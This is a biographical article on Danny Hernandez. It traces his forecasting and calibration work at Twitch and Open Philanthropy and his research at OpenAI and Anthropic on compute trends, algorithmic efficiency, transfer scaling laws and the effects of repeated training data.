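# Danny Hernandez: From Data Science at Twitch to OpenAI's Foresight Team and Anthropic

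## Who is Danny Hernandez, and how did he get from Twitch to AI forecasting?

Danny Hernandez is an AI researcher best known for measuring how fast the inputs to AI progress grow. At OpenAI, an AI laboratory, he helped show that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012. He later measured how much better methods had reduced the computation needed to get the same results. He was then an early researcher at Anthropic, another AI laboratory. Before OpenAI, he spent years at Twitch, a streaming site where people watch one another play video games, and he took up forecasting there.

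Most of what is public about Hernandez's career comes from his own account in two long interviews. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (2020), by Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, is a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) is an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, hosted by Spencer Greenberg. Hernandez's blog posts from Twitch and a few dated documents by other people fill some of the gaps.

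### What goes into an AI system

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one to recognise images, researchers show it a photograph with a known label. The network multiplies and adds numbers, starting with the pixel values, to produce a guess. The training procedure measures the error, works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce it, and changes them all slightly. After millions of repetitions with different photographs, the network can label pictures that were not in its training data. A language model learns in much the same way, but it predicts the next word of a text instead of a label.

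Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations all this takes. The developer pays for it before anyone uses the system, and each use of the finished network takes more compute.

Moore's law was originally an observation about how many transistors fit on a chip. Hernandez uses the name for the price trend that came with it, in which computation per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 32 in a decade. He told Koehler and colleagues that ordinary processors kept to this pace very reliably from 1960 until around 2000, and that their progress seemed slower afterwards.

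For decades, the compute used in AI experiments grew at a roughly steady pace. That changed in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. Earlier systems relied on rules that experts had assembled by hand. AlexNet was simpler and took fewer people to build. Hernandez remembers it beating the older systems by 10 or 15 percentage points, on hardware he compared to a souped-up gaming computer. He thinks anyone who saw the result could tell that neural networks would have commercial uses. People then began to spend far more on training them.

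Besides using more compute, developers can improve a system with more or better data, or with a better algorithm. An algorithmic advance can be a very small idea. Residual connections, which helped image models a great deal, mostly consist of passing a layer's input directly to the next layer. When a new model beats an old one, it is hard to tell from outside whether compute, data or algorithms made the difference, and nobody can separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of more compute without knowing how much compute each model used. Hernandez's later research starts from that problem.

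### Data science at Twitch

Hernandez joined Twitch in about 2011, when it still had the code name Xarth, according to his speaker biography in SF Station's *Build the Future by Predicting it* (2017), a notice for a public talk. He began as an analyst, studying what users did and why. He led the mobile team for a while, managed projects and then engineers, and learned most of his software engineering on the job. He ended up as what he calls "the kind of data scientist that produces evidence", using records of what people did on the site to make arguments about what Twitch should build. He sometimes used machine learning, but he told Koehler and colleagues that the right tool was more often something very simple.

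He described one such case in *Recently Watched* (2015), a post on Twitch's blog. The idea of showing viewers a list of the channels they had watched last had come up before but gone nowhere, because nobody knew whether it was worth building. Hernandez measured how much viewing already took place on such channels, counting only views longer than five minutes. Within a day, he found that 52% of viewing was on the five live channels that the viewer had watched most recently. A viewer's top five followed channels accounted for only 30%, partly because a viewer had to follow about 40 channels before five were likely to be live at once, and partly because logged-out viewers followed nobody.

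He circulated the analysis, and within a week colleagues were planning an experiment. Over two weeks, viewers who had the new list watched 1.1% more minutes than those who did not. Among logged-out viewers, the increase was 1.5%. The gains were small next to 52% because people had already been finding most of those channels without help. The experiment was still one of Twitch's most successful, and Hernandez called it his biggest win of the year.

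### Asking colleagues for probabilities

Hernandez most wanted to ask his colleagues what they expected to happen next. He couldn't learn this from records of past viewing, but it did not feel like a normal question. He said that reading two books gave him permission to ask it. *How to Measure Anything*, by the consultant Douglas Hubbard, is a guide to putting numbers on things that businesses treat as unmeasurable. *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes forecasting tournaments in which the pooled forecasts of the best amateurs beat those of professional intelligence analysts. He also attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. When a product manager claimed that a feature would raise revenue by 10%, Hernandez could now ask how likely that was, and later they could both look at what happened.

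He wrote up the method in *Flash Forecasting* (2016). It takes an hour with the leader of a project that has not launched. The facilitator and leader spend at most 20 minutes agreeing on an observable goal with a deadline. The facilitator then asks how surprised the leader would be to miss it, and shrinks the goal until a miss would be a surprise. That feeling usually corresponds to a probability of 60 to 80%, so the leader picks a number in that range and notes the reasons. Only after that, the facilitator brings in outside evidence, above all how often similar projects at the company succeed, and the leader may revise the number. One or two further forecasts cover bigger and less likely payoffs. Emmett Shear, Twitch's chief executive, was an easy first customer because he already made such forecasts in his head.

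In a companion post, *Why I'm Teaching Twitch to Predict the Future*, Hernandez argued for numerical forecasts using an example from Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis. A report had called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Its lead author meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when Kent asked around, people had read the phrase as anything from 20% to 80%.

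The evidence that the practice worked at Twitch is weaker. Hernandez cited a controlled experiment by Tetlock, conducted outside the company, in which an hour of training improved forecasts by about 10%. For Twitch he could report only that everyone who had put in five hours or more perceived a 5 to 10% improvement when they reviewed their own predictions. He also predicted, with 80% confidence, that forecasting would become part of how the whole company worked within two years. He moved to OpenAI before the two years were up, and the outcome of that forecast is undocumented.

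### The calibration training

One-to-one sessions do not scale, and people learn slowly from project forecasts. Hernandez thought a person might need to make them for two years to find out that they were overconfident about everything. Hubbard's book had a faster exercise for training calibration.

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Likewise, ranges they are 90% sure of should contain the true figure nine times in ten. Most people start out overconfident. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016), Muehlhauser, then responsible for forecasting at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that statements people make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. Practice on questions with known answers corrects this quickly. Someone who is right 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure can learn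 to say 65%.

Calibration exercises usually use trivia, which Hernandez thought appealed only to people who already liked the idea of forecasting, so he used questions about Twitch instead. As a data scientist, he knew the most important figures from the company's history by heart, and his colleagues had sat through presentations of many of them without much interest. A question might be how much the site had grown in a year, or how a product launch had gone before the employee joined. The employee answered with a probability or a range and immediately saw the true figure. Hernandez said two or three hours of this is enough for most people to become calibrated.

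He built the training in a day. He sent it to a company of perhaps a thousand people, and perhaps a hundred of them took it within a day. At the end he asked whether they would recommend it to a colleague, and 97% said yes.

Those figures are good evidence that people liked the training, but no evidence that anyone's forecasts improved. Testing that would have required comparing forecasts of real projects by people who had taken the training with forecasts by people who had not. Hernandez did not claim that forecasts had improved. When Arden Koehler, who conducted the 2020 interview, asked how useful the training had been, he said it took people from no interest in forecasting to being somewhat comfortable with it. Some of them turned out to be good at it, he said, and the others became willing to listen to those who were.

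Koehler also asked whether guessing at the past trains anyone to predict the future. Hernandez thought it could, provided the answer was truly hidden from the person guessing, but he cared more that the questions came from the field in which people had to make decisions. He considered it an open question whether calibration carries over from one field to another, because almost all the studies used trivia. He wanted somebody to train people on ten subjects in varying orders and test whether those who were calibrated in three would be calibrated in a fourth. Muehlhauser was somewhat more hopeful, citing Hubbard's claim that trained people went on to forecast better in real life, though the trial behind it was not randomised.

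A person can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who answers "50%" to every item in a list of statements, half of them true, is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true. Forecasters use the word "resolution" for the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Muehlhauser found it plausible that resolution comes mainly from knowing the subject.

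### Open Philanthropy and the turn to AI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was an obvious client for this kind of work because its staff had to judge what a grant would achieve years ahead, often with little data. By October 2016 it had hired developers to build a calibration game for its staff and had begun to attach probabilities to its grants. Muehlhauser also mentioned plans for sessions with an experienced "forecast facilitator". He didn't name the facilitator, but the description fits Hernandez, who had published *Flash Forecasting* the day before and listed Open Philanthropy there among the organisations exploring forecasting. Hernandez says he advised on the design of the calibration training and helped some of the programme officers, the staff who choose grants, make their first forecasts.

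In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), Prieto used the Brier score to assess 743 grant forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff had marked true or false. The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. Since about half the events came true, that total is roughly 0.25, minus a credit for resolution, plus a penalty for poor calibration. Prieto put the resolution credit at 0.037, which leaves a penalty of only about 0.004. The staff were therefore well calibrated, but their forecasts were only modestly good at separating events that happened from those that did not. Most forecasts had taken them seconds or minutes, and they usually graded their own. Nothing connects these results to Hernandez's sessions in particular,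 but they suggest that good calibration alone does not make forecasts very informative. Open Philanthropy later made forecasting a funding area of its own, as Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program*.

Hernandez was becoming more interested in AI. He had read a lot of science fiction and had long found the arguments for AI's importance convincing, but hadn't seen anything he could do about them. His friend Tom Brown had persuaded Hernandez to take online machine learning courses with him and to read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked with Hernandez there.

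The decisive push came from Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and told Hernandez that if forecasting excited him, the most good he could do with it was to forecast AI progress. Hernandez offered two days a week and agreed to three when Karnofsky asked. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Hernandez described Karnofsky as the person he most deferred to on how to do good. He also recalled hearing Karnofsky make the same case on stage at an effective altruism conference and feeling as though he were the only person being addressed.

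He also had practical reasons. Spreading forecasting through the business world looked slow, and would probably have to begin with start-ups that used it from the beginning, but people already wanted forecasts of AI.

It is unclear exactly when Hernandez began working on AI. In 2023 he said he started "around 2016" and placed "AI and Compute", the OpenAI analysis that made him well known, a few months later. But OpenAI published that analysis in May 2018, and the organisers of his talk on 2 May 2017 still introduced him, in a notice on SF Station, as a data scientist at Twitch who had spent the past year building a culture of prediction there. If "a few months" is right, he probably turned to AI in the second half of 2017, and 2016 is more likely the year he began dealing with Open Philanthropy. The exact date he left Twitch is undocumented.

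Hernandez had concluded that a forecaster's scarcest resource is time with good experts, who are busy and have to find the conversation worthwhile. To get that time with AI experts, he thought he needed to join a research laboratory.

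## What did he measure at OpenAI?

OpenAI had not advertised a job for someone like Hernandez, and he told Koehler and colleagues that nobody ever wrote a description of his job. He met somebody who worked there, whom he did not name, and talked to them more and more often. That person eventually became his manager.

He joined the Foresight team, which studied the science of machine learning and its large-scale trends. Most of its members were former physicists. OpenAI counted it among its safety teams, along with one that worked on how systems learn from human feedback and another that tried to understand what individual neurons in a network do. Hernandez thought that better predictions about AI made it easier to keep AI safe, and admitted that they also helped people build more capable systems. The team answered technical questions for OpenAI's policy staff and gave them measurements to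 show governments. Jack Clark, who ran the policy work, wanted governments to start tracking AI progress themselves.

In another of the team's papers, *How AI Training Scales* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei described the gradient noise scale, a number that predicts how many chips can usefully share the work of training. It measures how much the corrections computed from different training examples differ. When they differ a lot, averaging over many examples at once helps, and many chips can process those examples in parallel. Complex tasks turned out to allow more chips to share the work than simple ones.

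*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), led by Kaplan and McCandlish, found that language models improve smoothly as they grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data and compute. For compute alone, it has the form L = a × C^(−b), where C is the training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. Researchers fit the constants a and b to a series of smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks L by the same proportion, so a laboratory can estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Hernandez later used this method.

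### AI and Compute

His first project at OpenAI was with Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI published it in May 2018 as *AI and Compute*. Hernandez and Amodei wanted to know how much computation had gone into training the best-known large AI systems. They expressed it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 10^20 operations.

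Where a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications needed for one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise they worked from the hardware. AlexNet's creators had reported training it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at top speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that these had managed a third of it:

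2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Counting AlexNet's operations directly gave 0.0054, which is very close. They aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, and in most cases they checked the figure with the system's authors. That is precise enough because the trend is so steep that a threefold error shifts a system along it by only about five months.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which taught itself the board game Go, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Between the two, the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. Early commentators used 3.5 months, the figure in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).

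Better chips explain some of this growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the systems in the study trained on one to eight graphics chips. Over the next two years, the large ones used 10 to 100. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that compute could grow faster than the number of researchers because a PhD takes years, while the world was already full of chips used for other things, such as video games.

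In 2019, Girish Sastry, Clark and two of OpenAI's founders extended the analysis back to 1959. The estimates for these older systems are rougher, accurate to within about a factor of ten. From 1959 to 2012, the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. The "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding for AI fell sharply, are barely visible in the data.

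*AI and Compute* covers only the systems that used the most compute, and some very important results needed little. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in 2017, only about 15 times as much as AlexNet. Hernandez still thought it was obvious from the trend that governments should buy compute for universities. Academics could no longer check what industrial laboratories were doing, and he compared this to private companies owning all the particle accelerators.

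### What did the trend mean for AI progress?

OpenAI argued that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term. The largest training runs used hardware bought for less than $10 million, while the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long anyone could afford the growth in AI compute. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, but the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. A company prepared to spend $20 billion on one experiment could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government, spending 1% of GDP, could do so for 5 or 6. If new chips made computation a thousand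 times cheaper than expected, the trend could continue for another 3 or 4 years. It therefore had to end within a decade at most. Carey also noted that after even a few more years of this growth, experiments would use more compute than a mid-range estimate of what is needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years.

Carey thanked Hernandez for discussing the post, and the two seem to have disagreed about little. Hernandez later accepted that if compute had been driving a lot of progress, the end of the trend would slow progress down.

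Garfinkel raised a more fundamental objection in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, arguing that the trend could just as easily mean very powerful AI was further away than people had thought, though many readers had taken it as a sign that it was closer. People already knew roughly what AI systems could do. If reaching that level had taken far more compute than they realised, then each unit of compute was achieving less than they had assumed, and the growth in compute would also be harder to sustain. When spending on drug research rises sharply and the number of new drugs doesn't, people take it as bad news about drug research, and Garfinkel wanted a reason for treating AI differently.

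*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, expresses the disagreement as a rough equation: capability = compute × algorithms. If compute is higher than anyone thought and capability is fixed, algorithms must have contributed less. But according to the post, nobody can measure capability well enough to treat it as fixed, so part of the correction could be that the systems were more capable than people had thought.

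Hernandez commented on a draft of Garfinkel's post, but his comments are not public. In 2020 he told Koehler and colleagues that the compute trend had moved him modestly towards expecting more progress. He didn't think anyone could make a definitive case either way, and said that a lot depended on what a person already believed. This seems right, because measuring compute cannot show how much of the progress was due to compute unless someone also measures improvements in the algorithms.

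### AI and Efficiency

Hernandez measured algorithmic progress by how much less compute it took to get the same score on a test. This is the normal way to judge an algorithm in traditional computer science. AI researchers usually report such progress as a better score, but those scores are hard to compare.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet's performance as the fixed point. Hernandez led the work, and his friend Tom Brown helped with the first experiments. They took public code for well-known image networks and trained each one from scratch on ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs on which AlexNet had made its name. They stopped the count when a network matched AlexNet, meaning that the correct label was among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. The compute used is the number of operations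 per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through them. The number of images is the same for every network, so the comparison depends on the other two:

| Network | Passes through the images | Billion operations per image | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
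| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Accuracy alone is misleading. VGG-11, for example, ends up more accurate than AlexNet but needs more compute to reach any given level of accuracy along the way.

The best networks of 2019 thus needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made the same computation 11 times cheaper over the seven years. Hernandez often quotes a 25-fold gain instead, which runs only to 2018. *AI and Compute* also stops in 2018, so 25 is the right figure to combine with the 300,000-fold growth in compute.

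Neither number is very exact. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the networks' learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They got EfficientNet's figures from its creators instead of training it themselves. Reassuringly, the pace was almost the same for a harder target. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, halved every 17 months.

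Progress in translation looked faster, though the comparison rests on a single pair of systems. The Transformer matched seq2seq, a neural translation system from three years earlier, with 61 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown put seq2seq's training at 4 × 10^19 operations, and the Transformer reached the same quality a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10^18. But the worked example in *AI and Compute* gives seq2seq only about 8 × 10^18 operations, which would make the gain about 12-fold. The figures probably differ because the seq2seq researchers combined five separately trained networks and the example includes only one.

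### Effective compute

If a laboratory has more compute, and each unit of it also goes further, the two gains multiply. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the blog post that came with the paper in May 2020, compares this to adjusting for inflation: a unit of compute in 2019 bought more than a unit in 2012. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting year. For the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, this gives

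300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

Someone limited to the methods of 2012, but free to use bigger networks, more data and some tuning, would have needed 7.5 million times AlexNet's compute to match the largest systems of 2018.

Hernandez and Brown called this the most speculative part of their paper. It multiplies the 25, which comes from recognising photographs, by the 300,000, which comes from a program that plays Go. The product is correct only if methods had improved about as much for Go as for photographs. It also assumes that a 2012 method would have kept improving with more compute, but some old methods stop working beyond a certain point.

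A further assumption is that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes many innovations that do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. If so, a gain measured on AlexNet-sized networks may understate the gain for the largest systems, and compute and algorithms are not really separate factors.

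Hernandez agreed with Koehler that 25 was "more like a floor". His main reason was that the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own breakthrough. He thought the first system to do something new might do it with a hundred or a thousand times less compute than older methods would have needed. Efficiency had also improved faster in translation, and nobody had been trying to reach AlexNet's accuracy with as little compute as possible, so a deliberate effort would probably have reduced the compute further. These are decent reasons to think 25 is too low for the tasks researchers were working on hardest. They are weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because Hernandez and Brown only looked at tasks on which everybody agreed there had been a lot of progress.

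Before this result, Hernandez had been tempted by a simple picture in which good algorithms were always available and only needed enough compute. Afterwards he thought any model of progress that included only compute or only algorithms was "kind of doomed". Compute still accounted for about four-fifths of the 7.5 million-fold gain in this period, measured on a logarithmic scale. But much of that came from increased spending, which can't keep growing that fast for long. Moore's law contributed only a factor of about eight over six years, less than the factor of 25 from algorithms.

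This doesn't answer Garfinkel, because if algorithms improved as well, even more went into AI than the compute trend suggested, and the results have to justify all of it. Koehler asked Hernandez more or less this question: what if the inputs grow exponentially while progress is only linear? Hernandez answered that the economic value of neural networks seemed to be growing exponentially, from almost nothing around 2010 to noticeable improvements in Google's search engine, though he had only a few examples. He also suggested asking researchers which of two results was more impressive. On that measure he partly agreed with the pessimists, and guessed that the best results would turn out to be arriving at a constant rate.

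### Where the two trends stand now

The compute trend broke, as Carey had said it would. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report with the same title from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated the cost of continuing it. At Google's advertised prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450. To stay on the trend, the largest model would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. By June 2026 it would have cost more than the GDP of the United States. If cheaper chips halved prices every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also doubted that there would be enough chips, or that anyone could keep so many working together efficiently. They expected the trend to last two or three more years at most.

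They thought the trend had held until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but their own figures suggest that it was already slipping. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the trend predicted 20,000. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 by Carey's figures, so the record had only about doubled in more than two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. That is still far faster than Moore's law, but well below the tenfold annual growth that Hernandez and Amodei had found.

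More recently, Jared Kaplan, who worked with Hernandez on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. 10^26 operations is a little over a million petaflop/s-days, about the level the old trend would have reached at the end of 2021. McCandlish confirmed, in a comment that backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

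Algorithms, meanwhile, seem to have improved much faster than the AlexNet result suggested. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, with a score of 50% where the two are equal. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, they could compare models released years apart and estimate how much compute it took to reach a given capability at different times. They found that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold if the compute needed halves every 16 months, as it did for AlexNet.

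This fits Hernandez's view that 25 was a lower bound, though the two studies measure slightly different things. Hernandez trained every network on the same photographs, while Ho and colleagues compared finished models, so their measure of efficiency includes gains from better training data.

Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. By Hernandez's numbers, compute grew much faster than algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2018. If compute grows four- or fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, algorithms would contribute slightly more, so Kaplan's claim is plausible, although it relies on one company's view of its own models. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

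## What did he work on after the move to Anthropic, and what does he do now?

Dario Amodei, Hernandez's co-author on *AI and Compute*, was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December and said he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on product development and more on research.

The project was Anthropic, which seven people left OpenAI to found in January 2021, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Four of them had done research with Hernandez. Dario Amodei is now chief executive, and Tom Brown, who worked with Hernandez on algorithmic efficiency, is chief compute officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, co-wrote a paper with Hernandez that appeared just after the split.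 The other three founders are Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah.

Hernandez was an early researcher at Anthropic, but not a founder. He is not among the seven founders named in Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing, which Dina (2026) covers in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. He is also not on the lists that add an eighth founder, Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since the beginning.

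The exact date of his move is unclear, but his papers narrow it down. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (February 2021), the footnote "Work performed at OpenAI" applies to his three co-authors and not to him, which suggests that they had left and he had not. But he gave a personal email address for correspondence, as someone about to leave might do. By May 2022 he was publishing from an Anthropic address. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, he explained why he works on AI but not why he changed laboratories.

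### How much data is pretraining worth?

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge collection of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection from the field where they want to use it. Pretraining clearly helps when the second collection is small, and *Scaling Laws for Transfer* measures how much. Hernandez led the project and did most of the experiments, analysis and writing. Kaplan advised him from the start, McCandlish oversaw the work and prepared the data, and Tom Henighan maintained the code.

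As in his work on algorithmic efficiency, Hernandez held performance fixed, but this time he also compared networks of the same size and measured data instead of compute. The researchers trained some networks only on Python, a programming language. They pretrained others on 24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned them on Python. Network size and the amount of Python each varied by a factor of about 10,000. The researchers then measured how well each network predicted Python code outside its training data.

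Suppose a pretrained network reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on a little Python. A network of the same size without pretraining needs more Python to get there. Hernandez and colleagues called the extra amount the effective data transferred, and found that a simple formula predicts it:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
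- N is the number of parameters in the network, leaving out those that encode its vocabulary and the positions of words.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For a network pretrained on ordinary text, they are 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38.

Doubling the Python used for fine-tuning raises D_T by only about 13%, while doubling the size of the network raises it by 30%. Making a network ten times larger therefore raises D_T roughly as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. This matters when data is expensive, such as human judgements of which summaries are good.

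For a network the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a single character of Python, the formula gives

19,000 × 1^0.18 × 175,000,000,000^0.38 ≈ 360,000,000

The paper's figure is 370 million, and the difference is probably due to rounding. A model of this size trained only on ordinary text should predict Python about as well as one trained only on 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters, enough for a few short examples, multiplies this figure by 2.8, to about a billion.

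Hernandez and colleagues thought this might explain why GPT-3 did so much better when its prompt included a few examples. They called the calculation speculative, with good reason. It applies the formula to a network a hundred times larger than those they tested and to 100,000 times less data, and it treats examples in a prompt as if the model had trained on them.

They repeated the experiment with networks pretrained on half ordinary text and half code in other programming languages. By the same calculation, with 300 characters of Python, this mix was worth nearly seven times as much Python as text alone. They had expected more than ten times as much, so even closely related data seems to be a poor substitute for Python itself.

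Most of the benefit must have come from the ordinary text itself, rather than from any Python already mixed into it. The larger networks performed as if they had seen an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If stray Python explained this, deliberately adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose 4.5-fold.

The formula works only when the network has at most a tenth of the Python it would need to get close to its best possible performance. With plenty of Python, pretraining harmed the smallest networks, which never caught up with networks trained on Python from the start, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and compared it to an athlete who takes up a sport late and has to unlearn bad habits. They did not check whether better training settings would fix it, and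 thought large networks might behave differently.

They tested only one network design and one target, Python, so the constants may not mean much for other designs or targets. The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula with a "transfer gap", the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data, not pretraining, can reduce. It compares the two formulas on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but concludes that no existing theory is solid enough to show which form is correct.

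### What happens when a model reads the same text many times

Data became more important in 2022, when DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that laboratories had been training their models on too little text. The earlier advice on how much text to use came from the scaling-law paper that Kaplan and McCandlish led. Hernandez told Clearer Thinking that correcting this mistake brought a three- or fourfold gain in efficiency. But longer training needs more text, and he added that ideally none of it should be repeated.

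In practice, some of a language model's training data is always repeated. Web pages contain text copied from other pages, and software for removing duplicates misses many of them. Developers also deliberately repeat text they think is especially good, such as Wikipedia. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) examines how this repetition affects a model. Hernandez is the first author, and his co-authors include five of Anthropic's seven founders.

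Hernandez and his coauthors trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new to the model and 10% were repeats of a small sample. They varied the size of the sample but kept the repeated share at 10%, so a model might see 1% of the data 10 times, or 0.01% of it 1,000 times. They then tested each model on text outside its training data.

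Repeating data a few times or a great many times did little harm, but an intermediate number of repeats did surprisingly large damage. When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, it performed only about as well as a model half its size. The detailed results are slightly worse, and put it close to a model with 340 million parameters. Leaving out the repeats, which made up 10% of the training data, would have done much less harm.

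Hernandez and colleagues offered a rough calculation to explain this. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token on ordinary text, and a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2. On text that a model has memorised completely, the loss is zero. If the larger model gives up half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth, its average loss during training is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

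This is slightly less than 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at everything else. The model can't memorise a large sample that appears only twice, and it can memorise a tiny sample using little of its capacity. The harm is greatest in the middle, where memorisation is possible but takes up much of that capacity. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how many parameters the memorised text occupied. The damage did peak at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which developers can use as a warning sign.

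Larger models reach the harmful range after fewer repeats. Extending the trend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters suggests that training on the same text twice could hurt them, but the largest models in the study had only roughly a billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues expected the real damage to be smaller, because developers train the largest models on far more than 100 billion tokens.

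### Damage to the circuits that copy text

The second half of the paper examines what goes wrong inside the model. Other Anthropic researchers, with Hernandez as a co-author, had identified structures called induction heads, which help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. If the name "Dursley" appears early in a story and "Durs" appears later, an induction head locates the earlier occurrence and makes "ley", which came next there, more likely. The same mechanism works on names that are new to the model, so it is a simple form of generalisation.

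To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues gave their models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was text repeated at the most harmful frequency, the models' overall performance fell to that of models about 15% smaller, while their performance on the copying test fell to that of models a third the size. On a direct measure, the heads also got worse at finding the right earlier word, by the equivalent of a 32% cut in model size.

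The effect is easiest to see in a one-layer model. After the first half of "Potters", a normal model gave the correct ending a probability above 97% in the last three places where the name appeared, while the model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%. But one-layer models use a simpler copying mechanism than an induction head. The damage was less consistent in two-layer models, which do have induction heads, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the heads had become less active or other parts of the model were interfering with them.

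Repetition also spoiled the benefit of pretraining that Hernandez had measured a year earlier. In the worst case, a training mixture with 50% repeated data made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one a tenth of its size. Fine-tuning on Python repaired much of the damage, but the model still did worse than one trained on Python from scratch.

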